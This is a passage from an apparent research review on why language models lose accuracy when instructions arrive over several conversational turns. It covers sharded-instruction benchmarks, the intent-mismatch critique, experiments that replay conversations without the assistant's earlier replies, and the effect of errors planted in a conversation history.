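The main experiment used 627 instructions, 15 models and three conditions, with ten runs of each combination. It produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. The scores below are averages of the per-model results.

| Task | Instructions | What the assistant has to produce | Full | Concat | Sharded |
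|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | A Python function that passes the tests | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | 107 | A database query that returns the right data | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | 105 | The right calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | 103 | The right number | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | 120 | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | 92 | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

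The first four tasks are pass/fail, and the last two are scored from 0 to 100. Two models couldn't process the documents for Summary, so the Summary averages cover the other 13 models.

The 39% is a relative drop. Laban and colleagues divided the Sharded score by the Full score for each model and task, then averaged these ratios. GPT-4o kept 57.9% of its Full score by this measure, a drop of 42%, but its average score over the six tasks fell by 28 points. Relative drops and point drops are easy to confuse here, particularly because the introduction of both versions of the paper also mentions a 25-point fall from 90% to 65%. Those scores do not match the table of results, where the four pass/fail tasks average 84% in Full and 49% in Sharded. The opening figure of the 2025 version gives the drop as 35%, which the ICLR version changes to 39%, although the individual models' scores are the same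 in both.

Laban and colleagues' table shows lower scores in Sharded than in Full for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, although they write that every model got worse on every task. The exception is Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.7 on Data-to-text in Full and 27.9 in Sharded.

Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full scores, so lost information or awkward wording explains little of the drop for most models. These problems matter more for weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 64.1 to 47.7 on Database when it received the shards as a list in a single turn. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same division among systems that look up documents before they answer. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns.

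Stronger models had the problem too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest Full scores, kept 64.5% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%. A model's losses could also vary widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Code and from 95.4 to 33.3 on Actions.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. On Math and Code, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth, even though waiting left them fewer attempts. This is only a correlation, since the tasks on which models guess early may differ in difficulty from the others. Models also tended to patch old answers instead of starting again, and their programs grew. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in Sharded conversations and 668 in Full. On Summary, models neglected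 the middle of the conversation. After the eighth message, 20% of their citations went to documents from that message, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Because every model did each task ten times, Laban and colleagues could measure how much its scores varied. They defined three quantities for each instruction and then averaged them over all instructions:

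- average performance P, the mean of the ten scores
- aptitude A, the 90th percentile of the ten scores
- unreliability U, the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by about 15% from Full to Sharded (16% in the ICLR text, 15% in its opening figure), while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models became much less reliable and only slightly less able.

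On pass/fail tasks, this conclusion is due in large part to how percentiles are calculated. Each run scores 0 or 100. Under the usual method, linear interpolation, the 90th percentile of ten scores lies a tenth of the way from the ninth-lowest to the highest, and the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. With nine passes, the 10th percentile is therefore 90 and the 90th is 100. With six passes, the two lowest scores are both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0, while the 90th is still 100.

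| Passes out of ten | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, a model that drops from nine passes to eight becomes ten times as unreliable. If it then drops from eight passes to two, its aptitude and unreliability scores stay the same.

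Averaging over many instructions smooths these jumps but does not remove the problem. If a model has a 90% chance of passing any run of any task in Full and a 60% chance in Sharded, its expected aptitude is close to 100 in both conditions, while its expected unreliability rises from about 30 to about 96. The only change is a lower chance of success on every task. That could just as well be called a loss of ability, but under these measures it appears only as a loss of reliability.

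Aptitude on a pass/fail task drops only when the model passes at most once in ten runs. The 15% fall therefore suggests that a fair number of tasks went from solvable to almost never solved, although the two graded tasks also contribute to the fall. "Minor" probably understates the loss. According to the figures, models still solved many of the sharded tasks some of the time, so it can help a user to start a new conversation and try again, as Laban and colleagues recommend.

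The paper also gives worked examples of how a fall from 90% to 60% can arise. In one, a model always solves three of ten tasks, solves each of five others six times out of ten, and never solves the last two. The paper gives the model's unreliability as 60, but under the paper's definition it is 50, because five of the ten tasks have an unreliability of 100 and the rest have 0.

### Two messages, zero temperature and a task that did not suffer

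Because five or six tiny messages may be a harsh test, Laban and colleagues also tried larger pieces. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards into between two and seven pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 32, 45 and 56. Laban and colleagues conclude that any split makes models less reliable and that the number of pieces matters little. The first split caused the largest single increase for GPT-4o, but its unreliability kept rising with further splits.

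According to the ICLR version, a simple request split over two messages may be much less of a problem. Most instructions in the benchmark have three to five shards, so eight-shard instructions are unusually complex, and even half of one can contain many requirements.

The next experiment tested whether the variation came from randomness in how the models generate text. Temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model gives nearly the same reply to the same input every time. On 40 instructions with 20 runs each, lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in Full, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in Sharded. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from 16.0 to 6.8 in Full but rose from 49.8 to 51.0 in Sharded. With the user simulator at zero as well, both models still had an unreliability of about 30 in Sharded. Even at zero, hosted models are not perfectly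 repeatable, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The simulated user's messages also vary between runs. In Full, every run of a task starts from the same text, but in Sharded the simulator may change the order or wording each time. Lowering only the simulator's temperature reduced GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5, so some of the unreliability attributed to the model comes from variation in the test. The exact share is uncertain because the test used only 40 instructions.

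Translation was the one task on which models did not do worse when the work was spread over several turns. Laban and colleagues cut German documents of ten sentences into five pieces, and after each piece the model translated everything so far into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in Full, 43.4 in Concat and 42.1 in Sharded, and GPT-4o scored 35.9, 38.5 and 40.9. A new pair of sentences rarely changes the translation of the previous pair, so the model can add to its earlier work, whereas the last message in the snowball problem invalidates that work. Using several turns evidently does not lower performance by itself, at least for these two models and on BLEU, which captures little of a document's coherence. Laban and colleagues expect large drops where a task has several requirements and each new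 one changes the whole answer.

### What the setup favours

Some features of the test raise Sharded scores. A model gets one attempt in Full and Concat, but if it answers after each of five Sharded messages, it gets five attempts and only the best one counts. It can score by guessing a requirement that the user hasn't mentioned yet, or by recognising a well-known problem from its opening line. The conversation also stops at the first correct answer, so the model can't later replace it with a wrong one. If only the last answer of a complete conversation counted, the 39% drop would probably be larger.

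Other features of the setup lower scores. The simulated user doesn't normally object to a wrong answer and moves on to the next detail. Someone who does that in an ordinary chat has usually accepted the answer. The model also can't tell whether the user has finished. In the ICLR version, Laban and colleagues tested a hint telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average on the four pass/fail tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, as its score rose about seven points on Code and fell six on Actions. A warning at the start therefore isn't enough, but this one didn't indicate when the last detail had arrived.

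The scoring of Actions may also be unfair. These instructions ask for several tool calls, such as 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the answer must contain all of them. Suppose the assistant has already made the call for Taylor Swift when the user brings up Maroon 5. If the software carries out each call immediately, the sensible reply contains only the new call, because repeating the old one would play the songs twice. The benchmark would mark that reply wrong. It is unclear how often this happened, but it could account for part of the fall from 90 to 51.

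Laban and colleagues accept that their simulated users are artificial, but they expect real conversations to go worse. Real people may get frustrated, never mention some requirements or want something impossible, whereas the simulated user always supplies every requirement eventually. However, they also cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people asked to pass on a complete task through a chat window gave all of it 34% of the time, so many users give information much more freely than the simulated one. It is still unclear whether the drop in real use is larger or smaller than 39%, and the answer depends partly on how well simulated users represent real ones.

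### Unclear intent or lost ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants, and reject the idea that the models lose the ability to do the task. Training rewards models for being helpful, so a model given an incomplete request reasonably guesses what a typical user would mean and answers that. If the user then adds a fragment without correcting the guess, the model treats the guess as confirmed.

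They express this as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

where C is the conversation so far, R is a reply and the sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability that the model gives to an intent after reading the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability of the reply once the intent is clear. A model can be excellent at the second step and still fail because of the first. After the fourth snowball message, for example, 3 hours is the right answer to the most likely version of the problem. Liu and colleagues argue further that the conversation often doesn't contain enough information to identify the intent, so larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone.

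Their main evidence is an experiment with a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request. To guide the mediator, another language model compared failed conversations with successful single-turn prompts for the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task, and wrote a short list of rules. Averages over the four pass/fail tasks were:

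| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues report a Full average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but its four scores average 91.1. For GPT-4o-mini, they also tried a summary of the conversation, which reached 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns, which reached 56.5. Neither helped much, so they conclude that the models had not simply forgotten the facts. The mediator produced the largest gains on Actions, at 40 to 46 points, which would be expected if many failures there came from uncertainty over whether to repeat earlier calls.

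The experiment shows that the models can still carry out a clearly stated task, as the Concat results had already suggested. It also helps check whether the order of the shards matters, because Liu and colleagues had the user reveal them in a fixed, logical sequence. They did this because they believed the original test shuffled the shards, although according to the ICLR version, the simulator picks whichever shard fits best. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 with the fixed order and 50.4 in the original test, so a confusing order can't explain much of its drop.

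The theory is less convincing. Information is missing during the conversation, but the user has supplied every requirement by the last message, and putting the same shards in one message gives about 95% of the Full score. The mediator's success also weakens the theory. The mediator had access only to the conversation and some general rules, so it could not have recovered a requirement the user never mentioned. One published rule is to collect the numbers and details from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies, which looks more like tidying a transcript than learning a particular user's habits. With the mediator, the assistant not only gets a clear request but also no longer sees its own earlier answers, so the gains would look much the same if those answers had caused the trouble.

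The models in the original test lost about 40% of their performance and kept about 60%, with the share kept ranging from 50.5% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues instead report the loss as a nearly constant 60% whatever the model's size, which they take as a sign of a shared cause outside the models' ability.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-turn behaviour, with no other source of correct answers, can largely close the gap. The result held for five models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each task had only about 100 test instructions. This contradicts the claim that training can't fix the problem. It also supports Liu and colleagues' main point, because a model that improves through training on its own single-turn answers already had the skill to do the tasks.

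Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Working out what someone wants from several messages is a large part of an assistant's job, and a model that does it badly is a worse assistant even if it writes excellent code from a complete specification. The objection is strongest where a careful person reading the transcript would also be unsure what to do, as with the repeated tool calls. It is weak in the pastry case, where the user had asked for a total and the model never gave one.

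### Newer models

GPT-5.2's fall from 91.1 to 48.5 is larger than GPT-4o-mini's, so the problem did not disappear with the models of 2025. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) repeated the comparison with all 627 instructions and five models. It used a temperature of zero and scored only the last reply, so a lucky early attempt no longer counted. All five models still did worse in Sharded than in Full:

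| Model | Full minus Sharded, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The average gap is 18.6 points. Sharded scores averaged about 55, so the Full average was about 74 and the relative drop was about 25%.

The difference between this 25% and the 39% of 2025 shouldn't be credited to better models, because GPT-4o's own gap was 28 points in the first test and 19 in the second. The stricter scoring can't be the reason, since counting only the last reply can lower a Sharded score but never raise it. The lower temperature may have helped, or other details of the setup may have differed. It is safer to compare models within the new test, where GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 5.6 points smaller than GPT-4o's and Grok 4.5's is 2.9 points smaller. These are modest improvements over a model from 2024, and DeepSeek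 V3.2 and Qwen3-14B show none.

A high Full score again did not guarantee a small drop. Grok 4.5 had the best Full score of the five models, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less. All five had fairly large drops on Actions and Database, while Summary was the most stable task. The drops on Code and Math varied widely between models, so a benchmark that sharded only those two tasks could rank the five models quite differently from one built on Database.

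## Conversations replayed without the assistant's earlier replies

GPT-4o still failed many tasks at the end of a sharded conversation, even after the user had repeated every detail, although it could solve most of them in a new conversation. Its own earlier replies are a likely cause. To test this, researchers take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages, remove or replace the assistant's replies, and have the model write the last reply again.

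### What a replay measures

Let N stand for a placeholder such as "Acknowledged." The effect of taking the replies out is then

Q(model | U1, N, U2, N, …) − Q(model | U1, A1, U2, A2, …)

where both scores are for the reply to the same last request. The usual name for this swap is neutralization. A positive result means that the model does better without the earlier replies. Comparing a sharded task with its complete version changes the user's messages as well as the replies, whereas a replay changes only the replies.

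A replay can't show what would have happened if the assistant had answered differently, because the user would often have responded differently too. In the pastry conversation, replacing the invented croissant with "Acknowledged." leaves the user's next messages unchanged. If the assistant had instead asked which pastries Andrew made, a real user might have listed them all at once. A replay therefore measures the harm a bad reply does by staying in the transcript, but not its effect on what the user writes next. For this reason, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* describes its effects as conditional on the recorded user messages.

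The user's later messages also contain information from the removed replies. In one real chat from Huang and colleagues, a user wants a disk layout for a home storage server and invites the assistant to send a questionnaire first. The user's next message is a numbered list of answers, such as "Far less than 0.5TB per year". A model can still guess most of the deleted questions from these answers, so the replay understates how useful the questionnaire was.

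### Real chats with less history

Huang and colleagues replayed English conversations of five to ten exchanges from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chats with AI models. In the first version of the study, they kept only chats that contained a mathematical or programming keyword. The keywords included "class" and "method", so the filter also let through some policy discussions and creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answered every request from the second exchange on, once with each of five different histories. GPT-5 then compared the reply based on the full history with each of the other four on quality and staying on topic, with ties allowed.

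| History | What the model sees before the request | Compared with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized | The user's messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | Often better |
| Last turn only | The most recent message and reply | Often about equal |
| Assistant omitted | The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat lower quality, about equal on topic |
| Empty | Nothing | Much worse |

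Summaries shortened the models' replies by roughly a quarter at the median. One user asked three questions in a row about RMSProp, a method for training neural networks. With the full history, the third answer was 11,153 characters long and mostly repeated the second. With summaries, it was 3,754 characters long and addressed the third question.

Models could do without so much of the history partly because many requests didn't depend on it. GPT-5 sorted the user's messages into three groups: 36.4% were new, self-contained requests, 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without such feedback. In the first group, for example, a user asks for an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an unmade Wes Anderson one. Omitting the assistant's replies made little difference for these requests. It usually made responses to follow-ups worse, but the version without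 replies still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contain enough instruction for the model to start from scratch, as when a user wants the same program in Python instead of Java.

The 36.4% is a rough figure for chats of this length and kind. GPT-5 looked for signs of dependence in the wording, such as a pronoun without a referent or a mention of "the second one". That method would miss the user who mentions a cat and asks for easy flowers dozens of turns later, since nothing in the request refers to the earlier message. The figure also doesn't measure whether the assistant's replies matter, because a request can depend entirely on an earlier user message.

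### Whose replies, and which judge

Despite its title, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* mainly tested models on replies written by other models. The conversation histories kept the datasets' original replies, which in WildChat came from GPT-4 models. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier replies instead, and omitting the replies then compared more favorably with keeping them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had done better with the dataset's replies than with none, but they did worse with their own replies than with none.

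Worse replies from the smaller models would explain this, but so would a mismatch that the replay creates. The user's messages were written in response to the dataset's replies, which the replay replaces with the model's own. If the user complains that the second reference doesn't work, the complaint now applies to a reference in the model's list, which the user never saw. This makes the full history incoherent, and omitting the replies hides the problem. The experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the harm done by poor replies.

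The results also depend on how much of the conversation the judge sees. In the main comparison, the judge, GPT-5, saw all the earlier turns. When it saw only the user's messages, omitting the assistant's earlier replies did about as well as keeping them, or better. Huang and colleagues suspect that seeing those replies biases the judge toward answers that build on them. But without them, the judge can't check whether an answer about "the second one" concerns the right item. The true difference probably lies between the two results.

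In the main comparison, the judge also read the reasoning before each of the three open models' answers, so it could mark down a good answer because the reasoning rambled. When it saw only the final answers, what had been rough ties became a slight preference for omitting the assistant's earlier replies with GPT-OSS-20B and a slight preference for the full history with DeepSeek's model. One of the researchers checked 60 verdicts and agreed with the judge on quality in 54. That is reassuring about clear cases, but a 10% disagreement rate is large compared with differences this small.

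*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, had the same difficulty. It compared simply omitting the assistant's earlier replies with a method that rebuilds the history from the user's messages. On 51 pairs of WildChat replies by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini preferred the rebuilt history, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 preferred omission.

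Omitting the assistant's messages failed completely when the same researchers tried it on tau2-bench, and no judge was needed to see this. In this benchmark, an assistant troubleshoots a customer's phone service by running diagnostic tools. The tools' results appear only on the assistant's side of the transcript, so omitting that side removes them too. Three models solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history. Without the assistant's messages they solved none, because they kept repeating the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

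### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In their lead example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a function to plot data with UMAP, a method for showing complicated data in two dimensions, and the model set it to measure distance with the Jaccard metric. The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to t-SNE, another method of this kind. With the full history, the model carried the Jaccard setting into the new code, which the judge scored 3 out of 10. Without its earlier replies, it wrote standard t-SNE code, which scored 8.

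They call the setting a bug on the grounds that the t-SNE solver in the library scikit-learn can't use that metric, but it can. The metric also suits yes-or-no data, which this user apparently had, so carrying it over may have been sensible. The example shows an earlier reply shaping a later one, but it is poor evidence of harm.

A mathematics problem is a better example because it has a definite answer. John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that into 4-foot logs, gets five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. He has 64 usable feet, which makes 16 logs and 80 planks, so he earns $96. When told only the height, Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume as 44.2 cubic feet. It used that volume in every later reply and arrived at 16.3 logs and $97.80. The error came from a small arithmetic slip, as the volume should have been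 about 43.6 cubic feet. The assumed width would not have changed the answer, because it affects the tree and the logs equally. Without its earlier replies, the model combined the user's facts and answered $96.

Huang and colleagues looked for such examples among conversations in which omitting the replies had worked much better, so the examples show how pollution works but not how common it is. In a more systematic test, models worked through each of 103 sharded mathematics problems with and without their own replies in the history. Omitting the replies recovered part of the accuracy lost to sharding.

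In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, gpt-5.4-mini scored 56.1% on all 107 sharded Database tasks with the full history, 69.2% without its own replies, and 94.4% when it got the complete task in one message. Omitting the replies therefore closed about a third of the gap. Joining the user's messages into one did no better, scoring 63.6%. Much of the remaining loss must therefore come from something other than the assistant's replies. One cause may be the simulated user's rewording, which the researchers found sometimes distorts or drops a detail.

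Summaries worked well in real chats but didn't help here. When a second model faithfully condensed the history, gpt-5.4-mini scored 53.3%, slightly below its score with the full history. A faithful summary keeps any wrong guess in the history. Summaries seem to have helped in real chats mainly by shortening the history, which doesn't correct a wrong database query.

The assistant's old replies can also mislead a separate model call that reads them. In another experiment from the same work, a separate call to GPT-5-mini wrote notes on what the user wanted, and the assistant received these notes along with the conversation. On 20 hard mathematics problems, the assistant solved 60% without notes and 80% with notes based only on the user's messages. When the note-taker could also read the assistant's replies, the assistant solved 40%. Telling the note-taker to rely only on the user's stated requirements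 did not close the gap. These are single runs on few problems, but letting the note-taker read the replies also lowered scores on Code and Database.

### Neutralizing every earlier reply

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reports the largest replay experiment. The researchers took 2,973 finished sharded conversations by five models, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the same model write the last reply again. They graded the new replies with each benchmark's original scoring method, which for five of the six kinds of task is a fixed check, such as running the code against tests. The average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041).

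In points out of 100 that is 2.7, compared with an average gap of 18.6 between complete and sharded tasks. Neutralization therefore recovered only about a seventh of what sharding had cost. The average also hides large differences. Actions gained 22.3 points, while Code lost 13.3. Since all six kinds of task count equally, one can work out what happens without Actions:

(6 × 2.7 − 22.3) / 5 ≈ −1.2

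On the other five kinds of task taken together, then, removing the replies made the models slightly worse.

The gain on Actions may come partly from the scoring rule that the last reply must repeat every earlier tool call. A model whose earlier replies all read "Acknowledged." has to write the calls out again. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* explicitly told the assistant to repeat all calls, and omitting its earlier replies still raised GPT-5-mini's score on 23 Actions tasks from 34.8% to 82.6%. The researchers had picked tasks that the model usually failed, which exaggerates the gain, but selection alone can't easily explain a difference of 48 points.

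The placeholder itself may also hurt performance. After several turns in which the assistant has only acknowledged the user's details, a model that continues the pattern will acknowledge the last one too and never answer. This could be one reason DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points while the other four models gained about 7 on average. Huang and colleagues guarded against this with a system message explaining that the placeholders stood for answers already given. On Code, a simpler explanation for the loss is that the deleted replies contained usable drafts.

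Neutralization also makes the transcript much shorter, and a shorter transcript might be easier to use regardless of its content. To check this, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated "Acknowledged." until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. On 264 conversations, the short placeholders raised the average score by .069 and the long ones by .068, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −.039 to .035. Shortening therefore explains little or none of the effect. The control is limited because a model can probably skip over a word repeated 200 times more easily than 200 words of ordinary text.

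### Rescued and spoiled answers

On the four pass/fail tasks, 303 of the 595 conversations that had originally failed (51%) succeeded after neutralization, while 195 of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded (15%) failed. The first percentage is so much higher largely because there were fewer failures to start with. The net gain was 108 successes, or 5.6% of all 1,924 conversations.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because replies vary from run to run and the assistant gets some tasks right only some of the time. If neutralization had no effect, on average as many answers would go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Instead, 303 went from wrong to right and 195 from right to wrong, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The earlier replies did matter, but the 51% alone is weak evidence of how often they caused a failure.

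### Replacing one reply at a time

Replacing all the replies can't show which of them mattered, so *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* also replaced them one at a time, a procedure it calls Turn Surgery. Everything before the chosen reply stays the same, that reply becomes "Acknowledged.", and the model generates new answers to the remaining recorded user messages. Doing this on 237 conversations gave 1,440 usable re-runs, about six per conversation. At least one edit improved the final score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%).

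That figure covers only conversations in which the model had done worse than on the complete task. For pass/fail tasks this meant a score of zero, so an edit could not lower the score. Of the 157 pass/fail conversations, 76 (48%) had at least one successful re-run. The other 75 improved conversations must come from the 80 with graded tasks, a rate of 94%. Any increase counted as an improvement on those tasks, and a slightly different caption for a table will nearly always score a little higher or lower than the last one. Ignoring changes of .01 or less still leaves 72 of the 80, but at least one of several re-runs will often beat a poor score.

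Several tries matter for the pass/fail tasks as well. If a failed conversation has a chance p of succeeding when someone simply runs it again, the chance of at least one success in k independent re-runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per re-run | At least one success in 4 | At least one success in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% |
| 15% | 48% | 62% |
| 20% | 59% | 74% |

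A chance recovery rate of 10% to 15% would be enough to produce the observed 48% even if the edits had no effect. Rerunning the same failed conversations unedited, the same number of times, would measure the actual rate, but the paper reports no such baseline.

To test repeatability, the researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. In 43 cases (72%), all three runs gave the same result on whether the edit helped, hurt or changed nothing. In the other 17, the result varied between runs, so chance clearly has some effect. The 43 consistent cases don't prove that the deleted text caused the failure either, because even a trivial change in wording can alter a model's output, and at temperature zero the altered output may recur on every run. Testing for this would require a control edit, such as one that rewords a reply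 without changing its meaning.

The pattern of the rescues fits more than one explanation. The average edit raised the score by .148 when every conversation counts equally. If the graded tasks contributed little to this, about one edit in five rescued a failed pass/fail task. If rescues at that rate were scattered at random, the table implies that 59% to 74% of conversations would have at least one, but only 48% did. The rescues must therefore have been bunched, with several different edits rescuing some conversations and none rescuing others. This could happen if a mistake ran through several replies and deleting any one of them weakened it, or if some conversations were so close to the line between passing and failing that almost any change could alter the result.

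### A replay with a baseline

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* comes closer to settling the question. The researchers took 111 passages of prose or code from the assistant's replies in 30 sharded conversations. For each passage, they ran the last turn about 30 times in total, sometimes with the passage present and sometimes with it deleted. They also estimated how much the measured effects would vary by chance alone with that many runs.

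Deleting a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. The effects had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 12.5 expected from chance. Subtracting the variances gives an estimate of how much the true effects vary:

√(15.5² − 12.5²) ≈ 9 points

Sixteen passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points in either direction. About nine would have done so by chance, so a few passages do have large effects. The method can detect harmful passages, since deleting a false statement that the researchers had planted raised accuracy by 37 points. Deleting a statement that contained the correct query lowered it by 45. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Turn Surgery, which removes whole replies and lets the model rewrite everything after them.

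This also explains how the average effect can be close to zero even when some replies matter a lot. Most of the text has little influence on the last answer. Some of it misleads the model and some of it helps, so the gains and losses from deleting it all largely cancel out. In Turn Surgery, 58% of the tested positions made no difference to the final score, even though all the conversations had gone badly.

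Nobody has yet found a good way to predict which replies to remove. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, the effect of an edit was almost uncorrelated with its distance from the final request (−.005) and only weakly correlated with its relative position in the conversation (−.139). Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the request and the conversation whether the judge would prefer the full history, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only .61 out of 1.

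## Earlier turns that contain mistakes

Replaying a conversation without some of the assistant's replies can show that those replies made later ones worse, but the researcher can't choose which mistakes they contain. Planting mistakes gives more control. The researcher writes two histories of the same length and format, one with errors and one without, and asks the assistant the same question after each. Any consistent difference in accuracy then comes from the errors.

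### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

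Even so, the totals soon went wrong. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If a model gets every turn right with the same probability p, half of its runs survive for

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

turns. At 99% per turn, H is 69. An H of 15 corresponds to about 95.5% per turn, well below the model's accuracy on the first one, so it must have become less accurate as the conversation went on.

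Sinha and colleagues score each turn by the change from the previous total, so an error carried forward isn't counted again. If the model wrote 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 5, 65 counts as correct. In the lamp example, 112.50 counts as correct under the same rule. A falling score therefore means that the model keeps making new mistakes.

Accuracy could fall during a conversation because the transcript gets longer or because it already contains errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's replies with artificial ones with a set error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any loss since the first turn comes from length. Raising the error rate leaves the length unchanged, so any further loss comes from the errors.

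Longer histories and errors in the history both lowered accuracy, but larger models coped better only with length. Three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text plausibly, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is a plausible continuation. Models learn from worked examples in much the same way, and random labels in the history also hurt all five models in MT-Eval's classification test.

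Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before they answer, kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely text, and the software removes their old reasoning from the transcript. They also noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. This is a little puzzling, because a model that ignored the last total and added up all 100 numbers again would get the true total, which the scoring rule should mark wrong whenever the previous total was wrong. Either the models did start from the last total, or the scoring was more lenient than the stated rule.

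Telling the Gemma 3 models to think step by step gave no such protection. This result is harder to interpret because the planted history then had to contain invented reasoning as well as invented totals. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 early on but filled up its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. But the running total task is unusual because the last reply contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In most conversations, cutting old turns would also remove facts the model needs.

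Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in descriptions of failed runs by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are judgments based on reading annotations, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't do the task. The running-total results are much better evidence, but only about a very artificial kind of conversation.

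### What an error-free history hides

A small calculation shows why this matters for benchmarks. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time after a correct turn and 85% of the time after a wrong one. In the long run, its share of correct turns, π, satisfies

π = 0.95π + 0.85(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.85 / 0.90, or 94.4%. In general, with accuracy a after a correct turn and b after a wrong one, π = b / (1 − a + b). A benchmark that always supplies a correct history measures only a.

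| Accuracy after a correct turn | Accuracy after a wrong turn | Long-run accuracy with own history | Score with an always-correct history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 94.4% | 95% |
| 95% | 60% | 92.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 40% | 88.9% | 95% |
| 93% | 93% | 93.0% | 93% |

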